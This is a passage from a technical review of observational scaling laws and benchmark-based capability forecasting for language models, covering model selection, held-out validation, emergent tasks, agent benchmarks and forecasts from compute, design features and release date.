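S is a table of capability scores with one row for each available model, and S_M contains only the rows for the chosen models. The symbol ᵀ swaps rows and columns, ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by a number, and Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result.

The second part of the formula, (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹, measures how uncertain the fitted weights β will be. It is large when the chosen models have similar capability scores, because it is then hard to estimate the effect of a difference in capability. Multiplying by SᵀS converts this into the uncertainty of the predictions, added up over all the available models. Running every model gives the lowest possible value, which is three here, the number of capability scores. With a set whose value is 6, random noise in the results would cause twice as much total variance in the predictions as it would if every model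 were run.

With a single capability score, the formula reduces to the sum of squared scores for all models divided by the same sum for the chosen ones. Suppose five models have scores of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the budget allows two. Choosing −1 and 1 gives 10 / 2 = 5, while choosing −2 and 2 gives 10 / 8 = 1.25. Lower values are better, so the criterion favours models that are far apart. With three capability scores it also favours specialised models, which make it possible to tell whether programming skill affects the target task separately from general capability.

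The criterion uses no results from the target task, so an analyst can apply it before running the new benchmark. But it has two weaknesses. First, the published formula has no term for the constant α, so it rates the models at 1 and 2 almost as highly as those at −2 and 2 (2 against 1.25). Adding a column of ones to S corrects this, and the values become 45 and 3.75. Second, the theory assumes a straight line, but the fitted curve is S-shaped. The criterion therefore rates a very weak model as informative even if that model will score zero on the new benchmark and reveal almost nothing about the slope.

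### Searching whole families

Ruan and colleagues considered only sets of models that include or exclude each family as a whole, because they thought such sets would be easier to interpret and more likely to be adopted. With 21 families there are about two million combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all, whereas there are about 52 billion ways to choose 12 models from 47.

The table shows which families they recommend for budgets of 8, 12 and 20 models. Every set had to include Llama-2.

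| Family and sizes | Set of 8 | Set of 12 | Set of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | yes | yes | yes |
| MPT (7B, 30B) | yes | no | yes |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | yes | no | yes |
| Phi (1.5 and 2) | yes | no | no |
| Falcon (1B, 7B, 40B, 180B) | no | yes | yes |
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3B, 6.7B, 33B) | no | yes | yes |
| Llama-3 (8B, 70B) | no | yes | no |
| CodeLlama (7B, 13B, 34B, 70B) | no | no | yes |
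| Qwen (7B, 14B, 72B) | no | no | yes |

They also list sets of 8 and 12 models with at most 7 billion parameters each, for researchers with less hardware.

Half of the models in the set of 12 are missing a benchmark score in the published table. The four Falcon models have no HumanEval result, and the two Llama-3 models have no ARC-Challenge result. These scores are estimated, so anyone using the set should run the missing benchmarks first.

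### Chosen sets against random sets

To test the criterion, Ruan and colleagues repeated their GSM8K analysis with only some of the 47 weaker models that they normally used for fitting. They then measured the errors on the stronger models. With more than 8 chosen models, the curves had already settled close to those from all 47. The curves for 12 chosen models, as published by Ruan and colleagues, give almost the same accuracies at the compute of the smallest and largest Llama-2 models:

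| Prompt and compute | All 47 models | 12 chosen models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, Llama-2 7B | 6% | 7% |
| Plain, Llama-2 70B | 17% | 16% |
| Written reasoning, Llama-2 7B | 17% | 17% |
| Written reasoning, Llama-2 70B | 61% | 61% |

Randomly selected sets did much worse, even with 16 models. The plotted random sets all come from one fixed seed, so they don't show how often a random set would do well. The result is still plausible, because a random draw from this table will often contain many weak general models and few strong or specialised ones.

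The test supports the selection method more directly than it supports the recommended lists. The lists include Llama-2 70B and other models too large for the group of 47, so they cannot be the sets that Ruan and colleagues tested. The test also used only one benchmark, with three ways of prompting. A task that depends on a skill missing from the base benchmarks might need a different set of models.

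### Repeating the selection with current models

The recommended lists date from 2024 and no longer suit most new benchmarks. Their strongest model, Llama-3 70B, solves 52% of HumanEval. On a hard agent benchmark from 2026, nearly all the listed models would probably score zero, and the analyst would have no curve to fit. The lists still work for tasks easy enough to separate models of that period.

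For a harder task, the analyst should first compile a new table of base benchmark scores for models that can still be run, and calculate their capability scores. The analyst can then try the new benchmark on one weak, one average and one strong model. If the weak model scores zero and the average one scores 10%, most of the budget should go to models between the average and the strongest. One or two weaker models are enough to confirm the floor.

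The analyst then calculates the criterion for different combinations of families, using the code that Ruan and colleagues released or a few lines of new code. Each additional family doubles the number of combinations, and 40 families would give about a trillion. With that many combinations, it is more practical to start with one family and keep adding whichever family lowers the criterion most. An analyst who wants to report equivalent compute should include at least one family with several model sizes and published training compute. The analyst should also leave the strongest models out of the fit and use them to test it.

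Limiting the number of models made sense when most were free to download, but the cost of running a model now varies widely. The analyst can easily limit total cost instead, by adding up the expected price of running the benchmark on each model and rejecting any combination that exceeds the budget. The criterion also weights predictions for weak and strong models equally. If only the strong ones matter, the analyst can calculate SᵀS from their rows alone, and the search will favour models that reduce uncertainty at the top of the range.

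*Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) presents a method that addresses both cost and the choice of target range in a related problem, deciding which training runs to pay for when fitting a scaling law. The method chooses runs in sequence instead of fixing the whole set in advance, and favours those that should most improve predictions for expensive models. It did better than classical designs and often came close to the accuracy of fitting to the full set of runs with about 10% of the training budget. That saving may not carry over to benchmark evaluations, but the same approach is easy to try there. One can evaluate a few models, refit the curve, and choose the next model where the prediction is still most uncertain.

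## How well the predictions did on unseen models

A curve can closely match the models used to fit it and still fail on stronger ones. On IPA transliteration (converting text into the International Phonetic Alphabet), Ruan and colleagues' formula had a typical error of about 2 points on the models used to fit it and 31 points on the models left out. Only the second figure indicates how well the formula would predict the next model's score.

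### Designing the test

If an analyst holds out models at random, most of them will be about as capable as some model used in the fit, often one from the same family, so the test measures interpolation. To test how well the fit predicts stronger models, the analyst has to hold out the strongest ones.

Ruan and colleagues usually split the models by training compute, with 47 for fitting and 30 for testing, but models trained with more compute aren't always stronger. Phi-2 scores 58% on MMLU and 49% on HumanEval, yet it is in the fitting set because it used little compute. The supposedly stronger test models include BLOOM 176B, which scores 31% and 12%. BLOOM is easy to predict because many models in the fitting set resemble it. Splitting models by their score on the target task is a stricter test, which the researchers also tried on some tasks.

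The filled-in scores, the averages used for centring and the component weights must be calculated from the fitting models alone. The cutoff and the number of components must also be chosen using only those models. Otherwise, the formula will depend partly on the test models.

For comparison, Ruan and colleagues also report the errors of two simpler predictors, training compute and model size. Raw compute is a weak baseline when model families differ in efficiency. A curve fitted to the single base benchmark that best tracks the target task, or to PC-1 alone, would be a stronger one. They did test PC-1 alone, and on one task, unscrambling words, its error was 16 points, compared with 11 for compute and 5 for all three components.

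Splitting models by compute also puts members of the same family on both sides. Llama-2 7B is used to fit the formula, while the 13B and 70B versions are used to test it. If something about how Llama-2 was built raises scores on the target task, the fit already partly reflects it. Four families (Llama-3, Yi, Qwen and CodeLlama) are only in the test set, but CodeLlama was built from Llama-2, and Qwen is closely related to Qwen1.5, which is in the fit. A better test of how well a formula works for a new developer's models is to leave out one family at a time, refit everything and predict that family's scores.

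The published errors are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below are their square roots, which are easier to interpret. For example, a mean squared error of 0.0047 means a typical error of about 0.07, or 7 points out of 100. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so an analyst should also report whether the predictions were mostly too high or too low.

### Tasks called "emergent"

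Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities are "emergent", meaning that small models lack them and larger ones suddenly have them. Ruan and colleagues tested base models on seven of the BIG-bench tasks behind this claim, with two worked examples in each prompt.

For the three language tasks, the researchers used the normal cutoff of 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. On arithmetic, many models below that cutoff already scored close to 100%, which made prediction trivial, so the researchers fitted the arithmetic curves only to models with at most a quarter of that compute. The table gives typical errors on the held-out models, in points.

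| Task | Capability scores | Training compute | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 5 | 11 | 27 |
| Questions in Persian | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11 | 33 | 53 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13 | 27 | 72 |
| Two-digit addition | 6 | 22 | 57 |
| Three-digit addition | 17 | 27 | 76 |
| IPA transliteration | 31 | 65 | 30 |

Capability scores predicted performance better than compute did on all seven tasks, usually by a factor of two or more. The formula clearly failed on IPA transliteration, where it predicted no better than model size, although the caption to these results describes the formula as consistently the best predictor. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their base benchmarks do not cover the skill, which is plausible, since none of them involves phonetic spelling. Error on the models used for fitting was low, so it gave no sign of this failure.

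The errors are larger for arithmetic than for the language tasks, partly because the arithmetic curves are so steep. For three-digit subtraction, a tenfold increase in Llama-2-equivalent compute adds 5.5 to the log-odds. Near the middle of that curve, misjudging a model's equivalent compute by 26% changes the predicted score by 13 points. The formula can therefore give a nearly correct estimate of how strong a model must be to learn subtraction and still predict a particular model's score poorly.

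The subtraction result also depends on using three components. The error was 60 points with one or two components, more than twice the error of predictions from compute, and 22 points with four.

### Whether emergent abilities really jump

The fitted formulas may explain the apparent jumps. On the subtraction curve, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% with about 6 times more compute. Llama-2 13B and Llama-2 70B, neighbouring sizes in one family, differ by a factor of 5.4 in compute. With gaps that large, nearly the whole rise can fall between two models, so a plot of the family would show a jump. For word unscrambling, the same rise takes about 160 times more compute, so it should look gradual in any family with several sizes.

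Curves fitted to mostly weak models roughly predicted where stronger models would start to succeed. If abilities appeared without warning, the weak models' results would not contain that information. A good fit alone could not settle whether they do, because a logistic curve is smooth whatever the data look like.

Other researchers have attributed sudden gains to the scoring rule instead. If a task requires five correct steps and gives no partial credit, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time will solve 3% of the problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 77%. Steady improvement on the steps then looks like a sudden gain on the task. This explanation is compatible with Ruan and colleagues' findings, since it gives one reason a smooth curve might be steep.

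The results do not rule out abilities that the method fails to predict. The method needs some of the models used to fit the curve to score above chance, and it needs base benchmarks that cover the relevant skills. The prediction for IPA transliteration failed even though the curve fitted the weaker models well, so a developer could not have relied on the curve to foresee that ability.

### Chain-of-thought and self-consistency

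The curves for GSM8K, which Ruan and colleagues fitted to the 47 models below the normal cutoff, did well on held-out models. The typical errors, again in points, were:

| Prompting method | Capability scores | Training compute | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Chain-of-thought | 7 | 19 | 44 |
| Self-consistency, five solutions | 7 | 19 | 47 |

The formulas are accurate enough to support the claim that chain-of-thought helps strong models far more than weak ones. The predicted benefit at the compute of Llama-2 70B is 44 points, much larger than either curve's typical error. The case for self-consistency is weaker, because its predicted benefit at the same compute is 11 points and each of the two curves may be off by about 7. The tasks are so similar that both curves are likely to be wrong in the same direction, in which case much of the error will cancel out.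 A better check would be to calculate the gain for each held-out model and compare it with the predicted gain.

On BIG-Bench Hard, training compute alone gave reasonable predictions. Ruan and colleagues think that averaging over many tasks removed some of the noise. Compute still failed to predict the performance of the Phi models, while capability scores predicted it well. Capability scores therefore probably have a smaller advantage when predicting an average over many tasks, and a larger one for models with unusual training.

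### GPT-4 and Claude 2 as agents

For agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues used published results from two collections, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Each scored more than 10 points above the models used in the fit.

The AgentBench formula gives P, the log-odds of success before a small adjustment for the floor:

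P = 2.34 · MMLU + 0.82 · ARC-Challenge + 0.32 · HellaSwag + 0.54 · Winogrande + 0.60 · TruthfulQA − 0.42 · GSM8K + 2.63 · HumanEval − 6.37

The published table of inputs has no GSM8K scores, but the formula gives GSM8K little weight. It predicts between 37% and 39% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with any GSM8K score from 80% to 100%. The typical error on the two held-out models was 1.5 points, and the prediction for GPT-4 on AgentBoard was off by about 6 points.

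The predictions are impressive, but there are only three, and two concern the same model. A formula can come within 2 points of two models' scores partly by luck. Some of the inputs for Claude 2 were estimates, because its HellaSwag and Winogrande scores were missing. The AgentBoard result also depends on the number of components, with an error of 4 points for two components, 6 for three, and 13 to 14 for one or four.

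In a later check with less favourable results, Ruan and colleagues fitted the AgentBench curve to the weakest 80% of models and predicted the top 20%. The predictions followed the overall trend but were too low. Anyone using them to decide whether future agents would be capable enough to need safeguards would have underestimated the risk.

### Does coding ability drive agent performance?

HumanEval has the largest weight in both agent formulas, 2.63 for AgentBench and 3.36 for AgentBoard. Ruan and colleagues conclude that their method "identifies programming capabilities as driving agent performance". Taken literally, this means that teaching a model to program could make it a better agent. The AgentBench formula implies that raising the HumanEval score of a model like GPT-4 by 10 points, with every other score unchanged, would add about 6 points to its AgentBench score.

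The regression weights are weak evidence that better programming ability improves agent performance. They describe how models that differ on HumanEval also differ on agent tasks, and many things could cause both differences. Better instruction tuning, for example, may raise both scores without one causing the other.

The other weights differ too much between the two benchmarks to be interpreted as causal. MMLU has a weight of 2.34 for AgentBench and −0.10 for AgentBoard, while GSM8K has weights of −0.42 and 2.28. Unstable estimates from a small sample are a simpler explanation than general knowledge mattering for one set of agent tasks and not the other. The weight on HumanEval is more persuasive because it is high for both benchmarks.

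HumanEval's weight of 2.63 in the AgentBench prediction may still reflect how the researchers collected the scores, because HumanEval was the only base benchmark they ran themselves on the GPT and Claude models. A regression tends to give more weight to inputs with less measurement error. HumanEval scores also vary widely between these models, so the benchmark has a large weight in PC-1, the general component, which rises with the score on every benchmark. Multiplying the published weights suggests that about 1.2 of the 2.63 comes through PC-1.

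Real training on code also changes more than one score. CodeLlama-Instruct 7B, whose base model is Llama-2 7B with further training on code, scores 40% on HumanEval, compared with 12% for Llama-2 7B Chat. But it scores lower on MMLU (35% against 47%) and on the four other benchmarks in the table. With GSM8K left out, the AgentBench formula predicts that these differences together raise the odds of success by only 17%. The AgentBoard formula predicts that they nearly triple the odds.

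An experiment could settle whether coding ability improves agent performance. A researcher would train one copy of a model on additional code and another on the same amount of other text, tune both in the same way and compare them on agent tasks. Until someone does this for the models in question, HumanEval is best treated as a useful predictor of agent performance and coding ability as one possible cause.

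### Predictions published in advance

When Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, they committed to testing them on later models. By September they had collected 20 such models from eight families, including Llama-3.1, Qwen2 and Gemma-2.

The next table compares typical errors on the original held-out models with the errors Ruan and colleagues reported after adding the new models. The later figures seem to cover both groups combined.

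| Task | Original test models | With the later models |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Questions in Persian | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 13.0 | 11.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| GSM8K, plain prompts | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K, chain-of-thought | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Most errors grew only slightly, so the formulas had not simply overfit the first set of models. They also remained more accurate than predictions from compute on every task. On chain-of-thought, for example, predictions from compute had an error of 21 points.

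Predictions for plain prompting on GSM8K worsened the most from their earlier result, and Ruan and colleagues describe them as "a bit off". If the later figure averages 30 old and 20 new models, the error on the new ones alone was about 7 points, compared with less than 3 before. The newer models may have learned to reason step by step even when the prompt did not ask for it, or their training data may have included more school mathematics. We cannot tell from the published errors which explanation is right.

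A correction in July 2024 changed some results slightly, so the formulas now in the paper may differ a little from those published in May. The follow-up on later models covered only the "emergent" tasks and GSM8K. The paper reports no such test of the agent formulas, which were also published in advance and have the fewest held-out results.

### How much the cutoff matters

Ruan and colleagues also tested three harder benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard: GPQA (science), the most difficult level of MATH, and BIG-Bench Hard. The paper reports these results under the heading of preregistration, but the list of published formulas has none for GPQA or MATH, so they are better regarded as ordinary held-out tests. The typical errors were 3, 5 and 4 points, compared with 5, 11 and 16 when predicting from compute. Most models scored below about 25% on GPQA and MATH after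 correction for guessing, which makes the small errors on those two benchmarks less impressive.

The appendix probably misprints the cutoffs for these tests, giving them as 16.8, 25.2 and 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. All three would be below the normal cutoff of 8.4 × 10²², but according to the text, harder tasks need a larger cutoff so that enough models score above chance. If the exponent were 22, the values would be two times, three times and exactly the normal cutoff, which fits that explanation. With the printed values, BIG-Bench Hard would have only very small models to fit, nearly all of them at chance on MMLU.

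Changing the cutoff from task to task is sometimes unavoidable, but it lets researchers choose a favourable one. To check for this, Ruan and colleagues moved the cutoff step by step, so that the test set shrank from 60% of the models to 5%, and added up the squared errors across all the steps. The table shows the total for predictions from compute divided by the total for predictions from three capability scores. A value below 1 means that compute did better.

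| Task | Models sorted by compute | Models sorted by task score |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Questions in Persian | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 3.2 | 3.4 |

For the three GSM8K curves, the ratios were 34, 7 and 5, so the result hardly depends on the cutoff. The results for the "emergent" tasks are less secure. Ruan and colleagues report a much lower error in seven of the eight cases, but in one of these, word unscrambling sorted by score, the two totals are almost equal. The Persian result reverses when the models are sorted by compute, even though the single cutoff in the main test favoured capability scores by more than two to one.

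The subtraction results are also sensitive to the cutoff. At the normal cutoff, which the researchers had rejected as too easy for arithmetic, the error was 18 points when predicting from capability scores and 5 when predicting from compute. An analyst can avoid arguments over such cases by choosing a rule before looking at any test results, such as fitting only to models that score below 30% on the target task.

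### Intervals around a prediction

A single predicted score doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. The formula for Persian questions predicts a score of 2%, after correction for guessing, for a model equivalent to Llama-2 7B, and 43% for a model with about 38 times more equivalent compute. If the true slope were 20% lower or higher, with the curve still passing through the same 2%, the second prediction would be 26% or 60%. It is hard to tell these slopes apart using only the weak models' scores.

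Ruan and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for representative tasks and found that the observed scores fell within them. As expected, the intervals were wider for tasks where few models scored above chance, such as the Persian task. For these tasks, the interval is more useful than the central prediction because it shows how uncertain the prediction is.

Standard formulas for these intervals assume that models are independent, but prediction errors within a model family tend to go in the same direction. If each family has three models and half of the error variance is shared within a family, 47 models provide about as much information as 24 independent ones. A safer method is to draw whole families at random with replacement, repeat the entire fit on each of a few thousand such samples, and record the predictions. The middle 95% of these predictions gives an interval for the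 curve. An interval for one new model must be wider because individual models also scatter around the curve.

### Tests by other researchers

Two studies from 2026 test related ideas on new data, though neither repeats the original fits. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of training compute. The estimates fitted to earlier generations of models mostly held for later ones, except in mathematics, where the highest typical scores for a given amount of compute kept rising. The study supports using S-shaped curves and splitting models by date, but it predicts scores from compute, so it does not test whether benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks.

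In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question and use the family test that the 2024 paper lacked. They gave 54 open models from 23 families text versions of 13 psychological tasks. In one task, the model must say whether a letter matches the letter two places earlier. In another, it answers questions and rates its confidence.

For each task, they left out one family, calculated PC-1 from the other 12 tasks and used it to predict the missing family's scores. The typical error was 1.56, apparently measured in standard deviations of the scores across the training families. This is large, although a few unusual families can inflate it. Adding PC-2 reduced the error by 3%, but the interval ran from a 2% increase to a 16% reduction, so the gain was not reliable.

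One reason is that these tasks have less in common than ordinary benchmarks do. PC-1 explained 39% of the variation in their scores, compared with nearly 80% in the main table of Ruan and colleagues. Part of that gap exists because Hou and colleagues rescaled the scores on every task to the same spread. Some tasks also had little variation for the formula to predict. In a betting task, 37 of the 54 models always placed the same bet, so they got the same score regardless of ability.

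PC-1 had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. That is stronger than the relation Kearns found on BIG-Bench Hard, so PC-1 may add less information beyond model size on these tasks. But after Hou and colleagues removed the effect of size, PC-1 still explained 27% of the variation.

They also tested whether knowing what kind of ability a task is supposed to measure improves the predictions. They sorted the tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and added each model's results on the other tasks in the same group to the prediction. The error fell by 3%, again with an interval that included zero. About 15% of random groupings did at least as well.

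To check whether their tests could detect real groups, Hou and colleagues simulated scores with groups about as distinct as those in human data. The interval for the gain excluded zero in only 26 of 100 simulations, so the fact that it included zero for real models is weak evidence against such groups. The comparison with random groupings detected the simulated groups in 97 of 100, so its failure to find them in real models is fairly good evidence that these models' abilities do not fall into the groups psychologists use for people. Analysts should therefore choose base benchmarks by how well they predict held-out model families, rather than by the ability they are named after.

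## Forecasting models that do not exist yet

A future model has no benchmark scores, so the analyst must forecast its capability before using the fitted curve. This forecast can be based on training compute, the model's design or its release date.

Both steps have errors. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

total error ≈ √[(slope × capability error)² + (curve error)²]

where the slope is how much the task score rises per unit of capability. On a logistic curve, with capability in log-odds, the slope is about 25 points per unit at a score of 50% and about 5 at 95%. Suppose that the curve has a typical error of 7 points and the capability forecast has an error of 0.8 units. The total error is about 21 points if the predicted score is 50%, and about 8 points if it is 95%. A poor capability forecast therefore does most harm in the middle of the curve.

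The errors may also be related. A new training method could raise general capability above the trend and raise performance on the target task even more, so both steps would give predictions that are too low.

### From training compute

The simplest approach is to fit one curve to the compute of models from all families. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, write the general form of such a fit as

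score = γ + (1 − γ) · σ(α + β · log(C))

where C is training compute and γ is the score from guessing. David Owen's pooled fits for BIG-Bench and MMLU are of this type, with the same α and β for every family, and γ set to zero or replaced by a similar offset in his best versions. The only input is compute, so an analyst can enter the budget of a model that nobody has trained.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Owen could predict the average score on BIG-Bench but not the scores on its individual tasks. One likely reason is that some errors cancel in an average. If each of 25 tasks had an independent error of 20 points, the error of their average would be only 4 points. If the tasks shared a quarter of their error variance, the error of the average would be about 11 points.

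Averaging also smooths out sudden rises. If ten tasks each jump from 0 to 100% at different amounts of compute, their average climbs steadily in steps of 10 points. An analyst can extend that trend without knowing which task will jump next, so a good forecast of the average is weak evidence about when models will master a particular task.

A curve fitted to compute alone also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated the size of this effect on their capability scale with the formula

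capability = k · ln(C) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute within one family, and b is the quality of the training recipe. They estimated k from three families with four models each, then measured how fast b had risen among the most capable models. The last two columns of the table below apply their estimates to a model released two years from now.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual rise in b | Gain in two years, same compute | Gain in two years, 10 times the compute |
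|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.08 |

The three families differ in how much of past progress they attribute to compute, but they give similar forecasts if compute keeps growing. If compute stops growing, their forecasts range from 0.52 to 0.80 units. Compute-based forecasts are thus least reliable for predicting what would happen if developers changed their spending, even though that is their main appeal.

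Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but their estimates range from no reduction to a 50-fold reduction. They also assume that better methods help small and large training runs equally, an assumption they lacked the data to test.

### From compute and model family

Sloth (short for "skills scaling laws"), a method by Maia Polo and colleagues, lets a developer who has trained only one small model make a more specific forecast for a larger model with the same recipe. Owen's pooled curve does not use the small model's results to learn about the recipe, and fitting a separate curve for the family would require several models.

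Sloth assumes that a few skills determine all the benchmark scores. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, in family f, the level of skill k is

θ_k = α_{f,k} + β_{k1} · log(N) + β_{k2} · log(D) + β_{k3} · log(N) · log(D)

and its score on benchmark j is

score = γ_j + (1 − γ_j) · σ(λ_j · θ + b_j)

The weights λ_j show how much benchmark j depends on each skill. All families share the same values of β and differ only in their starting level α_{f,k}, which Maia Polo and colleagues call the family's efficiency. Ruan and colleagues gave each family its own slope as well as its own starting level.

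The formula has separate terms for parameters and tokens, so two models with equal compute can have different skills. The last term lets extra data help large models more than small ones. If β_{k1} and β_{k2} were equal and β_{k3} were zero, only total compute would matter.

As a simplified example with one skill and no guessing, suppose the shared curve predicts 30% for a typical 7B model and 70% for a typical 70B model. A new family's 7B model scores 40%, which is 0.44 higher in log-odds. Adding 0.44 to the log-odds of the 70B prediction raises it from 70% to 78%. If the family's advantage grows with size, the forecast will be too low, because Sloth assumes the advantage stays constant.

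Sharing skills between benchmarks reduces the number of values to estimate. With 12 benchmarks, three skills and 15 model families, Sloth has 114 values to estimate, while a compute curve with a separate starting level for each family on each benchmark has 216.

Maia Polo and colleagues expanded Ruan and colleagues' dataset to 30 model families. In their main test, they left out one family at a time, except for its smallest model, and predicted the performance of its larger models. They treated base and instruction-tuned versions as separate families, but when testing one version, they never used the other to fit the formula. This avoids one of the leaks between related models that can make a forecast look too accurate.

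Sloth often had lower errors than the alternatives, which included Owen's pooled curve and a version of principal component analysis that predicted the components from compute. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of a version without shared skills, so assuming shared skills did not make predictions worse. However, the test did not follow the order of release, so later families could help predict earlier ones, which can't happen in a real forecast.

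Sloth can also predict scores on a new task. The analyst forecasts the larger model's skills, uses existing models to fit a logistic curve from skills to task scores, and applies that curve to the forecast skills. Maia Polo and colleagues predicted the HumanEval scores of Llama-3 70B and its instruction-tuned version this way and report decent accuracy. Few models had results on AgentBench, so they had to remove the separate starting level for each model family to avoid overfitting.

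They also used the method to predict the benefit of letting a model try a problem several times. If a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The analyst has to calculate the chance of solving a question at least once in several attempts for each question before averaging. If a model solves each of two questions 10% of the time, ten attempts raise the average from 10% to 65%. If it solves one question 20% of the time and never solves the other, the average also starts at 10% but rises only to 45%. Maia Polo and colleagues used seven models to fit a curve for each question in MATH, a set of competition problems, and their predictions for three larger models were accurate.

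A developer should be more careful about using Sloth to decide how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. For about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, the fitted formula gives 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion tokens to maximise reasoning, but 0.37 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens to maximise knowledge. Sixteen of the 18 allocations that Maia Polo and colleagues list appear to lie at the limits they set to keep the answers within the range of their data, so those limits determine most of the advice.

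### From design choices

Sloth puts everything distinctive about a recipe into the family's starting level, which is unknown until the developer has trained at least one model. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict scores from the recipe itself. It describes 92 open base models, released from 2019 to 2024, by features of their architecture and training data, including the number of layers, the method of encoding word positions, and the shares of code, web text and books.

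Many developers don't publish the composition of their training data. Liu and colleagues therefore had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and classified the results. Among models whose true share of web text in training was known, that share correlated at 0.92 with the share of web-like text they generated.

The predictions come from decision trees, which sort models by a series of questions, such as whether code makes up more than 20% of the data. The table gives the average absolute error, in points, on models left out of the fit. "Median" means predicting the median score for every model, and "log-linear" means a formula based on the logarithms of the parameter and token counts.

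| Benchmark | Median | Log-linear | Trees, parameters and tokens | Trees, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 13.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| MMLU, five examples | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Adding design features reduced the error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28% compared with trees that used only parameters and tokens. The largest reduction was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On GSM8K and MMLU, switching from the log-linear formula to trees reduced the error much more than adding the design features did.

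These errors do not apply to models larger than those in the data. A tree that splits models at 50 billion parameters makes the same prediction for a 100B model and a 1,000B model if they fall on the same side of its other splits. Liu and colleagues say their method is meant for interpolation, within roughly 10 million to 100 billion parameters and 50 billion to 3 trillion tokens.

The method is more useful for choosing between training recipes at a familiar model size. Models with more than 20–25% code in their training data tended to do better on HumanEval but worse on language benchmarks, and 15–25% code seemed a reasonable compromise. Since other differences between the models could explain this, Liu and colleagues trained 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures. The results mostly agreed with the predictions, although each run covered only 10 billion tokens.

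### From release date

Outsiders rarely know the compute or design of the next leading model, but they can extend a trend over time. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast the benchmark scores of the best models available at a given date or amount of compute. Each method starts from either compute or release date, then predicts the benchmark score directly or first predicts a general capability score and derives the benchmark score from that.

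The one-step method fits

score = σ(a · x + b)

where x is the date or the logarithm of compute. The two-step method fits

z = c · x + d

score = σ(e · z + f)

where z is either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the line for z only to models on the frontier, meaning that no earlier (or cheaper) model had a higher value. They fitted the second curve to all models, because they expected the relation between capability and benchmark score to be the same for strong and weak models.

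They tested the methods with backtests, which make forecasts using only the data available at a past date and compare them with what followed. They sorted 38 models by date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table shows typical errors, in points, averaged over six benchmarks. The second column covers all test models and uses their actual capability scores as inputs. The last two columns cover only frontier models and use no information about them except compute or date.

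| Capability score | Already known | Forecast from compute | Forecast from date |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Elo | 8.0 | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| None (one step) | – | 11.9 | 12.5 |

The best method predicted PC-1 from a model's release date, then predicted the benchmark score from PC-1. Its error of 8.2 points is only slightly higher than the 6.8 points for models whose PC-1 was already known, although the comparison is rough because the two errors were measured on different models. The increase is small partly because the forecasts covered short periods, some only two months long. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

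Release date predicts the performance of frontier models better than that of models in general. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the performance of all models directly, the error was 14.6 points using release date and 10.2 using compute. Developers release small, weak models every month, so release date is a poor guide to a model's ability unless the model is among the best of its time.

Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, date and Elo, for their actual forecasts because more leading models had Elo ratings than complete benchmark results. An Elo rating only compares a model with others in the same pool, so a forecast of 1,400 is relative to the models of early 2025.

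### How the two steps work in practice

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on the agent benchmarks SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench consists of 40 cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning, with a score of 1 for human experts. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with a simple harness, and used METR's results for eight models on RE-Bench.

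An approximate version of the SWE-bench forecast shows where the uncertainty comes from. In the table of results that Pimpale and colleagues published, seven models had the highest Elo rating of any model up to their release. A line through those seven rises by about 77 points a year and reaches 1,400 in January 2026. Fitting a logistic curve to the 14 models with both an Elo rating and a SWE-bench score gives roughly

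log-odds = 0.013 · (Elo − 1,250) − 1.75

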